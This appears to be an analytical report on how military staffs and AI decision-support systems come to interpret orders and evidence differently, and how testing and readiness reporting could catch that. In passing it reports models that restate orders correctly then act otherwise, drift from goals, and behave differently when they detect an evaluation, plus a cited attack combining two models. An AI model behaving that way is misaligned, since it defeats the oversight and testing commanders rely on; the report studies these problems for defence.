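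One objection is that independence is easy to get and worthless without accuracy, since even a coin toss makes errors unrelated to anyone's. A force needs a second reader that is accurate and makes different mistakes, which is hard to produce on demand. Byun and Wilder tried various prompts to make models less likely to repeat human errors, and only one of their dozen combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation between model and human errors. In that case, they told the model to reason as a contrarian when forecasting the results of social science experiments. The model's own forecasts got worse, but combining them with the human forecasts gave an error about 6 per cent lower than that of the human forecasts alone, compared with 3 per cent lower for the ordinary prompt.

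The more serious objection is the time it takes to reconcile different readings. If the operator and the system each misread 10 per cent of 200 tracks independently, they will disagree on about 36 of them. Resolving these would take 72 minutes at two minutes each, but a missile may arrive within one minute. Staff can ignore any disagreement that wouldn't change the order. For the rest, the commander can decide in advance what to do if time runs out, for example that the ship holds fire on a possible airliner but shoots at a probable missile. That rule is also an order, so the operator and the system have to interpret it in the same way. Under a heavy missile attack, a commander may reasonably give up the operator's reading, but should then expect the system's errors to go unchecked.

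## Methods for exposing and reducing divergence

Some methods expose divergence so that somebody can deal with it, and others try to prevent it. Prevention suits orders, categories and limits, while exposure is usually better for assessments of evidence. Most trials of these methods measure how fast people work or how good their output is. Very few test whether the person and the machine interpreted the same input in the same way.

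### Marking observations and inferences

An officer coming on watch may count the same evidence twice if the system mixes its own inferences with what the sensors recorded. To prevent this, the system labels every entry in the picture as observed or inferred. For each observation, it records the sensor and time. For each inference, it records the time, the person or program that made it, and links to the observations behind it. If "probably hostile" links to the radar track on the same screen, the officer can see that the inference isn't a second piece of evidence.

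Staff had reviewed the entry for the school at Minab several times, so a single "last updated" field could have made it look up to date. A safer record would list the date of the last review separately from the date of the newest image that anyone had compared with the entry.

There is little direct evidence on how well such labels work in a headquarters, and the case for them rests mostly on incidents like Minab. They can fail because the boundary between observation and inference is blurred. A fused radar track, for example, is already a conclusion drawn by software. A language model that summarises forty reports may also drop the labels. And if most entries in a database carry old dates, staff under pressure will probably ignore the dates.

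### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One method is to have the operator examine the evidence and record a judgment before seeing the system's. This makes any difference between the two visible. It also addresses automation bias and keeps the judgments more independent, because the operator can't copy the system's.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) directly measured agreement between people and a machine. Online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. They judged the proposed trajectory, saw the verdict of an "AI Mission Computer" (actually a fixed script), and made a final decision. Ninety people worked with a computer that was always right, and another ninety with one that was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in a particular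 kind of weather. Within each group, some people saw only charts of the trajectory, while others first saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle.

People without this background information reached the same verdict as the perfect computer 60 to 85 per cent of the time before seeing its answer, compared with 80 to 95 per cent for people who had the information. With the unreliable computer, the information made people significantly less likely to end up endorsing a wrong verdict, but those with the most information still endorsed about 40 per cent of the wrong ones. People with the most information also reported more effort and mental demand, although they had no time limit.

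Everyone in the experiment judged first, so it doesn't show that judging first helps. It also doesn't compare seeing the background information early with seeing it late, because the comparison group never saw it. That group didn't know what the weather was, so they couldn't have learned that the computer failed in certain weather. The people who did see the conditions also learned the computer's assessment of them, which was always correct, before they judged the trajectory. Some of their advantage may have come from that assessment.

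An agreement rate that matches a computer's reliability doesn't prove that the operator can tell when the computer is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues treat 60 per cent agreement as ideal when the computer is right 60 per cent of the time. Over 100 trials, an operator who was always right would agree with the computer 60 times. But an operator who agreed with 40 of its 60 correct verdicts and 20 of its 40 wrong ones would also agree 60 times, and would be right only 60 times.

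The best evidence on whether operators should make a judgment before or after seeing a model's answer is still the comparison by Shi and colleagues, in which people who saw the model's answers did worse on the items it got wrong. The Mars experiment showed that a first judgment is much more useful when the operator has enough information to make one.

Separate judgments take time. A headquarters that approves hundreds of targets a day couldn't get one for each target, but it could for a random sample. If staff had judged one in twenty of the 13,000 targets in Iran without seeing the software's label, the 650 comparisons would have given a fair estimate of how often their judgments differed from the software's labels, though the sample would have missed most individual errors. Operators in a hurry may also record the label they expect from the system instead of making their own judgment.

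### Alerts when readings differ

Once both readings are on record, software can compare them and, if they differ, alert someone with the authority to act. The alert shows that the readings diverge, but not which one is right.

If an operator and a system each independently misread 10 per cent of 200 tracks, they will disagree on about 36 and both misread about two. Alerts flag the disagreements but not the shared errors. Whether the operator always accepts the system's reading or always keeps their own, the final list will contain 20 errors. The alerts reduce that number only if someone can find out which reading is right. A team that settles four out of five disagreements correctly would end up with about nine errors.

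To resolve conflicting labels from human and machine operators, the team needs new evidence, such as data from another sensor or a recent photograph. An alert that shows only the two labels encourages the operator to defer to whichever party seems more reliable in general.

Alerts also depend on what the two parties record. If the watch officer and the threat-ranking program enter only the action they recommend, their entries can match even when they interpret the boats differently. A short form with separate entries for the object, its activity and the proper response would expose the difference. It would also take longer to fill in and would produce more alerts, including some about differences that don't matter. Warnings that covered a large part of the target database did not prevent the strike at Minab.

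### Back-briefs from a machine

In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate their orders. Madison and colleagues also describe the back-brief, in which subordinates present their plan in detail, including routes, timings, risks and the resources they still need, so that the commander can correct it before anyone moves. Madison and colleagues cite the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003 as an example of what can happen without this check. Units relied on radio without meeting face to face, misunderstandings followed, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines by mistake.

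A machine could follow the same steps. At the river crossing, the system would state the purpose of the operation and how it interpreted "without enemy interference". It would list its assumptions, such as which bridges can carry tanks, and the events that would lead it to move the drones. The commander would correct any mistakes, and the system would store the corrections with the order. This addresses differences in how the commander and the system interpret orders, which the other methods mostly do not cover.

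The closest test of this comes from civilian office work. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an agent that planned coordination tasks and drafted emails, showed its reasoning and paused for approval. Participants considered these pauses critical to delegating safely. They could also save their preferences as policies and templates for later sessions. As they did so, their rating of how well the agent matched their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7, and the effort they reported fell from 3.20 to 1.88. But the ratings of the match measure perceived agreement, and they might have risen partly because people got used to the agent.

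The main weakness is that a system can restate an order correctly and then act on something else, as one model did in the goal drift experiments. Staff can test for this by changing one of the stated assumptions. If the system says its plan relies on the eastern bridge carrying tanks, they can tell it the bridge is too weak and ask for a new plan. If the plan stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that assumption. They would need to run each version several times, because the plans may vary even when the assumptions stay the same.

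### Displays that explain the system

A transparent display shows people how a system reached its output. Military researchers usually use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which the US Army Research Laboratory introduced in 2014. Level 1 covers the system's goals and proposed actions, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. If software recommends sending a particular drone, a level 1 display names the drone, level 2 adds that it was chosen for speed, and level 3 adds its likely arrival time and the margin of error. Such displays address divergence that arises because people see only the final label or ranking.

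van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military and about half based on SAT. The overall trend favoured transparency. Nine experiments measured situation awareness, with mixed results, and two found a higher workload. Most of the participants were not experts in the task.

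Some of the more realistic experiments took place in simulated nuclear control rooms with licensed operators. Operators rated their own awareness higher when messages stated which equipment had failed and why, but not when messages stated only the failure. When an automated agent ran the whole plant, operators made fewer checks and detected fewer faults if they had extra displays of the agent's activities. Displays meant to help people supervise a system can apparently also draw their attention away from the plant.

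Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, came closer to testing meaning. They had 193 students and other volunteers choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. A program recommended one, and was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Everyone saw how the program compared the vehicles. Half also saw which hazards it had taken into account and how much each had changed its score, so they could notice if it had left one out, such as a thunderstorm. Participants also had to say whether the program's information was accurate, so they could choose the right vehicle and still fail by misjudging the program's reasoning.

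With the fuller display, people accepted 94 per cent of good recommendations while understanding the information correctly, up from 88 per cent with the simpler one. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and people reported a lower workload. However, the fuller display didn't help them catch bad advice from the more reliable program. They rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 67 per cent with the simpler display. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the extra information less carefully when the program was usually right, although they didn't track where participants looked.

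A display may need to show more than how confident the system is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a similar vehicle task and found that transparency made people more accurate, but information about the program's confidence did not. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback intended to adjust people's trust to the right level brought no improvement either. In the warship example, too, the operator needed the software's prior as well as its final figure.

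Much of this recent work comes from one group at the University of Western Australia and uses versions of the same task, so the results are less independent than the number of papers suggests. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a paper from the group, puts the effect of transparency on accuracy in the group's earlier studies at 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium. But Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies by various researchers and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The difference isn't very surprising, since "transparency" covers everything from a few icons to pages of text. An armed force would have to test its own display, including on cases where the system is wrong.

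### Matching a system to a person's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to reduce differences between humans and machines over what to do. It planned three and a half years of work on medical triage, first for small units and then for mass casualties (DARPA, 2022). The work would compare algorithms matched to a person with unmatched ones. The programme also aimed to produce a numerical alignment score that would help people decide how much to trust an algorithm (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

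Researchers first measure how a medic makes hard choices, for instance how much the medic favours patients from the same unit, or prefers searching for more casualties to treating those already found. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a version in which a language model scores each option on such attributes and a separate statistical model then makes the recommendation. The second phase of the work has moved to cybersecurity.

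*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the evaluation team's triage results. Sixty-four military medical staff, most of them combat medics, reviewed decisions by algorithms that matched their own priorities to different degrees. They trusted the better-matched ones more, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so matching accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Participants who were willing to delegate chose the matched algorithm over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices.

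The results concern values and willingness to delegate. A medic and an algorithm might both aim to treat the most urgent patient first but choose different patients because one of them has missed internal bleeding. If sharing the medic's values makes the medic more willing to delegate, such a mistake could become harder to catch. The medic's priorities may also be the wrong ones to copy. If orders require treatment by medical need alone, an algorithm matched to a medic who favours the home unit will reproduce that preference against orders.

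### Speed and quality in staff trials

The US Air Force has run some of the largest public trials of people and AI working together on battle management. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build tools in about two weeks, and crews compare working with and without them. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the first sprint took place in April 2025.

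In DASH 2, the tools had to match weapons to targets, and Henley reports the results in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In DASH 3, which included British and Canadian operators, they had to draft whole courses of action, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force wing involved. In May 2026, a follow-on called MASH chained together three tools from different companies, which identified objects, matched capabilities to them and drafted plans, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

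| Trial | Speed | Quality of output | Agreement on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options | About as accurate as people | No figures published |
| DASH 3 | Up to 90% faster | 97% of the best tools' options viable, against 48% of people's | No figures published |
| MASH | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one participant's account | Analysis under way in the published account | No figures published |

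The speed gains are large enough to be believable even if the exact figures change. The quality comparison in DASH 3 is less balanced because it compares the best tools with ordinary human performance. People also added weather effects by hand, so the trial couldn't show whether crews and tools would interpret a forecast the same way. A course of action can be viable and still serve a purpose the commander didn't intend. The Air Force collected data on workload and teamwork in DASH 2, but the published account gives no numbers.

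Producing more options also creates a new way for human and machine interpretations to diverge. Two companies in DASH 2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem. Software would therefore have to choose which few to show, and the officer might never see the option that best fitted the order.

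A similar claim about speed concerns Thunderforge, a planning system from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it would combine agents from Scale AI, software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a Breaking Defense item saying that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster in independent testing, with output at least as good as that of control groups. But the item promotes an eBook by Scale AI and doesn't name who did the testing, and the summary doesn't make clear whether the teams used Thunderforge. No test report appears to be public, so the figure is best treated as a vendor's claim.

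During mission analysis, a staff works out what an order requires, so this would be a good stage to test whether the staff and an AI system interpret the order the same way. An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, compared a traditional staff with an AI-assisted one at this stage. The AI-assisted staff showed gains in efficiency and written products but still needed human oversight. Testers could go further by having the staff and the system each list the tasks an order implies, then comparing the lists before either sees the other's.

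### Training crews with their system

Joint training lets people learn how their system interprets information and where it goes wrong. The crew trains with the version and settings it will use on operations. Instructors include cases that the system gets wrong, and crew members predict its output before they see it. Afterwards they review the cases they predicted wrongly. This addresses false beliefs about the software, such as some staff members' assumption that Maven would flag outdated intelligence.

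Research on exposing and reducing divergence is at an early stage. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) lists the selection and training of human partners for AI among the remaining research gaps. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes an effort to build a simulated command task for such research. The effort began with a survey of experienced officers and other specialists. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compares ways of familiarising people with an AI teammate before high-stakes work.

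In the Mars experiment, after a few practice rounds and ten trials, people who could see the weather were better at resisting a computer that failed in certain conditions. This suggests instructors should show crews the circumstances of each failure, because crews can't tell from an overall error rate when to be suspicious.

In DASH 3, operators' trust grew as they used the tools. One lieutenant, initially sceptical, came to see some of the outputs as "80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. That attitude is sensible, but it doesn't show that the lieutenant could tell which parts of a plan still needed work. The Patriot crews of 2003 had also trained with their system and learned to trust it too much. After long practice, a crew may also stop checking the system's outputs independently.

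Updates can also make a crew's training outdated, even when they improve the tool. In DASH 2, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A crew trained on the old version would know many errors that the new one no longer made, but would have had no practice at spotting the rarer ones that remained, so it would need new training cases.

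## How readiness assessments could cover interpretation

If an update makes a crew's training outdated, higher commanders would expect to learn of it from the unit's readiness report. Readiness is a unit's ability to carry out its assigned tasks. American units report theirs through the Defense Readiness Reporting System, which is based in federal law, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Readiness Reporting System* (2023).

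### How a US unit reports readiness

The detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *Readiness Reporting Guidance for the Defense Readiness Reporting System* (2024). A unit assesses both its missions and its resources.

For each mission, the unit has a list of mission-essential tasks. Each task has conditions, the circumstances the unit must work in, and standards for how well it must do the job. A supply battalion might have to deliver fuel at night, under threat from drones, within six hours. The unit judges whether it can meet the standard, taking into account its training and experience, the likely threats, and its performance in realistic settings.

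For resources, the unit reports separate levels for personnel (P), equipment and supplies on hand (S), the condition of that equipment (R) and training (T), plus ordnance where it applies. Together these produce an overall C-level, where C-1 is the best. A unit at C-3 or C-4 can't report that it is fully capable of its core mission.

Units report at least once a month and within 24 hours of any change in their overall status. Commanders may use judgement in assessing missions, but they can't raise or lower their unit's C-level for subjective reasons unless a general or admiral in the chain of command grants a waiver.

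The resource levels wouldn't show that a crew and its software interpret inputs differently. A headquarters could have every post filled, every server running and every course completed while its staff misunderstand what the software's label "hostile" means. A mission assessment could show this, but only if somebody had written a standard for it. Commanders must already comment on one kind of divergence, which occurs when data that the reporting system fills in automatically about a unit don't match other records.

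There is also a precedent for adding something new to readiness assessments. ExecutiveGov's *DOD Issues Memo on Assessing Joint Force Readiness to Accomplish Missions* describes a Pentagon memo on measuring whether units can operate when their networks are congested or under attack. The Department of Defense now requires tactical units to build this into the conditions and standards of their existing tasks. Interpretation also affects many tasks, so it could be added the same way, without a new rating beside P, S, R and T.

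### Readiness levels for technology and its users

Other scales, such as technology readiness levels, rate equipment rather than units. Technology readiness levels grew out of NASA's work in the Apollo era and run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where successful missions have proven the system. In *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, Salazar, See and colleagues point out that the scale leaves out how people and the technology interact. A classifier could reach level 9 even if crews regularly misread its labels, as long as the missions succeeded.

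Human readiness levels fill part of this gap. They also run from 1 to 9, and became an American national standard in September 2021, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022). The laboratory describes an Army technology that was not ready for its users because key functions were hard to use and nobody had required that a soldier be able to carry it. At the middle levels, developers test prototypes in simulations. At levels 7 and 8, representative users try the finished design in operational settings, and level 9 requires systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together.

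Tests at the upper levels of the Human Readiness Level scale could reveal that users misread a system, if the evaluators looked for it. But the scale rates whether a technology is ready for people to use safely and effectively (Steelman and Handley, 2021, *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*), and it doesn't rate the particular crew on watch.

Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, report that the Pentagon is adopting the standard and adapt it for AI. At every level, a system would have to pass a technical check, such as accuracy, and a social one, such as whether users can understand its output. Their example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs. Engineers, technicians and managers interpret the same failure records differently, and the model is meant to reduce this subjectivity. It probably would,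 but staff who all adopt its ranking will agree with one another even if the model has misinterpreted the records.

Britain has similar rules, known as JSP 912, for designing equipment around its users. Salazar and colleagues compared them with the human readiness scale and found that the two overlap substantially. JSP 912 also requires each project to identify a human factors lead, so somebody is responsible for the problem. But both apply to the development of a system, and neither replaces a regular report on the unit that uses it.

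### A proposed framework for AI

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that a system can reach technology readiness level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne is an Air Force test pilot and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University. They propose that an AI system should have to reach a minimum on each of five criteria:

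- Alignment: its behaviour stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: tests across varied and difficult conditions support relying on it.
- Governance: named people are accountable for it, track its versions and monitor it in use.
- Data readiness: its training and test data represent the conditions it will face.
- Human readiness: its users have the training and procedures to work with it, and know its limits.

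Leaders could still field a system that fell short on one criterion if the need were urgent, but the shortfall would be on record.

Evaluators using this framework would come closer to detecting divergence than those using the older scales. Alignment tests could show that a system had misread its orders. Justified confidence includes how well people and the system work as a team, and evaluators could use exercises or surveys to check whether operators know the system's error rate. But none of the criteria requires testers to give a crew and its system the same input and compare their interpretations. An operator might know that a system has a 5 per cent error rate and still wrongly assume that the top item on its threat list is the one most likely to be hostile.

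Browne and Bailey recognise that a system can be ready at deployment and become unready later, and they suggest rerunning the tests automatically whenever developers update the model. This would catch new faults in the software, but it wouldn't show whether the crew still understood the system. They also admit that governance can turn into box-checking and that judgements about human readiness can be subjective. The framework is a proposal, and they report no trial of it.

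### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Rerunning old tests also assumes that the tests suit the system. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined whether this holds for agentic systems. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous military systems, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and found 240 distinct testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examined, at which stage and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, from basic performance to human-machine teaming, and three stages, from testing components to monitoring after deployment. They also interviewed a dozen specialists.

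They examined what each method assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can divide its possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It invents new actions, and whether it acted correctly depends on the whole sequence of steps |
| They know its inputs in advance | It chooses sources while it runs |
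| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It can gain tools and subagents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so variation accumulates |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities and can drift from its goal |
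| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Its agents exchange free text that nobody specified beforehand |
| A person can supervise it | It is opaque and keeps changing, and it can leave little time to step in |

There is some experimental evidence against the assumption about parts and wholes. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which each of two models complied with less than 3 per cent of attacks when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined the models got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time.

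According to the researchers, the problem lies in the reasoning that connects test results to a decision. Suppose a planning agent passed 500 simulated river crossings in May, and a commander relies on it for a real one in August, after it has accumulated three months of memory and gained two new data feeds. The test results may all be accurate, but the commander also needs a reason to think the agent still behaves as it did in May, and these changes weaken that reason.

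Armed forces can deal with declared changes to a model by freezing it, tracking its versions and retesting it after each release. But Richard and colleagues found that this practice offers no method for a system whose behaviour changes while its configuration stays the same. An agent that remembers previous watches can change in this way every day. Wiping its memory would restore the version that passed the test, but would also remove the continuity between watches that made the agent useful.

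One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its readiness assessment. At intervals, testers give the frozen copy and the working system the same sample of live inputs. If their answers differ by more than the system's normal variation between runs, the evidence from that assessment no longer applies.

Richard and colleagues give much less attention to the assumption about human supervision. They identify it but don't assess how to restore it, for two reasons. Supervision depends on the operator and the system together, so testing it requires methods for studying people, which their review didn't cover. Judging whether an operator relies on a system to the right degree also requires first measuring how the system performs. Their ten testable claims concern the other seven assumptions, so a force could support all ten and still not know whether its operators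 would notice if the system misread something.

For the rest, the review argues that armed forces can support narrower claims than "the system is safe". Testers might show that an agent is acceptable for one role under stated conditions, that software checks its most serious actions against fixed rules, or that its variation stays within a known range. Where no evidence is possible, the review recommends making someone responsible for the decision to use the system and setting conditions under which that decision expires. The review covers only public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Its argument about agents is also untested.

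### A fully ready headquarters with a new model

Suppose a naval headquarters uses software that labels vessels to help it watch a busy strait. On the first of the month, the headquarters reports that it is rated C-1 and is fully capable of its core mission. The following week, technicians install a new version of the software's underlying model. Such updates should become common, because the Department of War (2026) wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release.

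The old model mislabelled 10 vessels in every 100, mostly by classifying fishing boats as attack craft at dusk. The watch knew about this problem and caught eight of the ten errors, so two remained. The new model mislabels only six in every 100, mostly by classifying ferries as landing craft when they turn towards the shore. The watch has never seen this mistake and catches only one of the six. Five errors now remain, so the headquarters as a whole is less accurate even though the model has improved.

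None of this changes the readiness report. The headquarters has the same people and workstations, the equipment works, and the staff have passed their course on the software. The Department of Defense requires an update within 24 hours if the unit's overall status changes, but somebody first has to notice the change. Even if the commander suspected a problem, suspicion alone wouldn't justify lowering the C-level without a waiver. The commander could lower the mission assessment, but would have no measurement to support the decision.

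### What a standard might look like

*Cognitive Integrity as a Strategic Asset*, a post by genxtechwriter, calls for commands to set baselines for human-machine agreement, differences in interpretation and model drift. It doesn't specify how to measure any of the three or what levels would be acceptable. It also proposes a dedicated cell under a general or admiral to maintain the baselines and enforce shared meaning. Enforcing shared meaning would help with orders and categories, but it could suppress useful disagreement about evidence.

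The table below illustrates how a mission-essential task for the headquarters might read. It is not an existing standard, and a force would need to run trials to set the numbers.

| Element | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Task | Interpret vessels and orders with the assigned software |
| Conditions | The watch uses the software with the version, settings and memory it has in service. It works through 200 scripted vessels, with normal sensors and time limits. Operators record what each vessel is, what it is doing and the right response before they see the software's answer. Testers plant 40 divergences. |
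| Standard for orders | The watch and the software give the same answer to at least 19 of 20 questions about categories, boundaries and priorities. |
| Standard for evidence | Testers report kappa between the watch and the software, and between two operators. There is no pass mark. |
| Standard for detection | The watch reports at least 32 of the 40 planted divergences before an order depends on them, and settles at least 28 of the 40 correctly. It raises no more than eight alerts on vessels where the readings match. |
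| Expiry | The result expires after 90 days. It expires at once if the model, prompt, data sources or orders change, or if a monthly comparison with a frozen copy shows an unusual shift. |
| Owner | The head of operations, by name, reports the result and can restrict use of the software. |

Testers might plant a divergence by giving the software an old database record or the operators a misleading briefing. The software is wrong in 20 of the 40 cases and the operators' briefing is wrong in the other 20, so a watch that always trusted either one would settle only 20 correctly. Each case includes a way to find the answer, such as a second sensor or a recent photograph.

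Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, has no pass mark because the easiest way for the watch to raise it is to copy the software. The testers know the right answers, so they can also count the vessels that both the watch and the software misread.

An expired result would show higher commanders that nobody had tested this watch with this version of the software, but the headquarters would not have to switch it off. If the watch failed the test, the commander would have to explain the failure in the report, as the Department of Defense already requires for any task standard that a unit misses.

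### Gaming, cost and false precision

Some units would practise the script to get good ratings, so testers would need fresh cases each time and should come from outside the unit. Browne and Bailey recommend independent evaluators for AI systems because developers tend to be optimistic about their own work. The limit on unnecessary alerts stops a watch from passing by flagging everything. Some models can detect an evaluation and behave differently, which is harder to prevent. Recorded inputs from real watches would probably be harder for a model to identify as a test than invented ones.

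At two minutes per vessel, the full test takes each watch nearly seven hours. A headquarters with four watches would spend about 27 hours on it every quarter, not counting the testers' time. That may be acceptable four times a year, but not after every update.

A shorter test could cover updates. Technicians would run 5,000 recorded vessels through the old and new versions overnight and find the cases where the labels differ. The watch's knowledge of the old version is most likely to mislead it in these cases. If there were 150, each watch could work through 40 of them in 80 minutes. The short test would miss errors that both versions share, so it couldn't replace the full one.

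The scores would also look more exact than they are. A watch that reports 32 of 40 planted divergences scores 80 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent. A watch that notices 70 per cent in the long run would still report 32 or more about one time in nine, and one that notices 85 per cent would report fewer than 32 about one time in seven. Treating a single pass or fail as decisive, or folding the result into the C-level, would be a mistake.

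Existing scales have the same difficulty. The human readiness scale that Salazar and colleagues describe has 74 yes-or-no questions and gives managers a single number. Its developers checked whether different assessors reached the same conclusion about a past case, but the paper doesn't give the result. For interpretation, the report should give the counts, such as "31 of 40 noticed, 26 settled correctly, tested on 3 June with version 5.2".

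### Whether slowness is the greater risk

The Pentagon's current leadership would probably object that any new test slows the force down. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War told senior officials that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

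The argument for this is reasonable. If certification takes six months, the headquarters spends six months with an older model that may make more mistakes, and an enemy that updates faster could gain an advantage, so delay can lead to deaths too. But the strategy gives no estimate of the risk of delay or of deploying too early, and which is greater probably depends on the system. For example, a late update to a maintenance scheduling program matters less than a misread label on a ferry.

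Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Department of War measures success by how quickly it adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. This fairly describes the monthly figures on deployment speed, but the department also orders measures of AI's "mission impact" and wants feedback from operators within days. A test of how well a watch team works with its software could provide both.

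The argument for speed is a strong objection to a long test that a model must pass before anyone can use it, but a much weaker objection to an 80-minute test the day after installation. The headquarters in the example could install the new model on Tuesday and learn on Wednesday that the watch was missing the ferry errors. The commander could then keep the model and train the watch to check ferries, or go back to the old version until the watch was ready.

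The department could still drop the test. The board presumably couldn't waive readiness reporting altogether, because it has a basis in statute, but a standard for interpretation that existed only in department policy would lack that protection.
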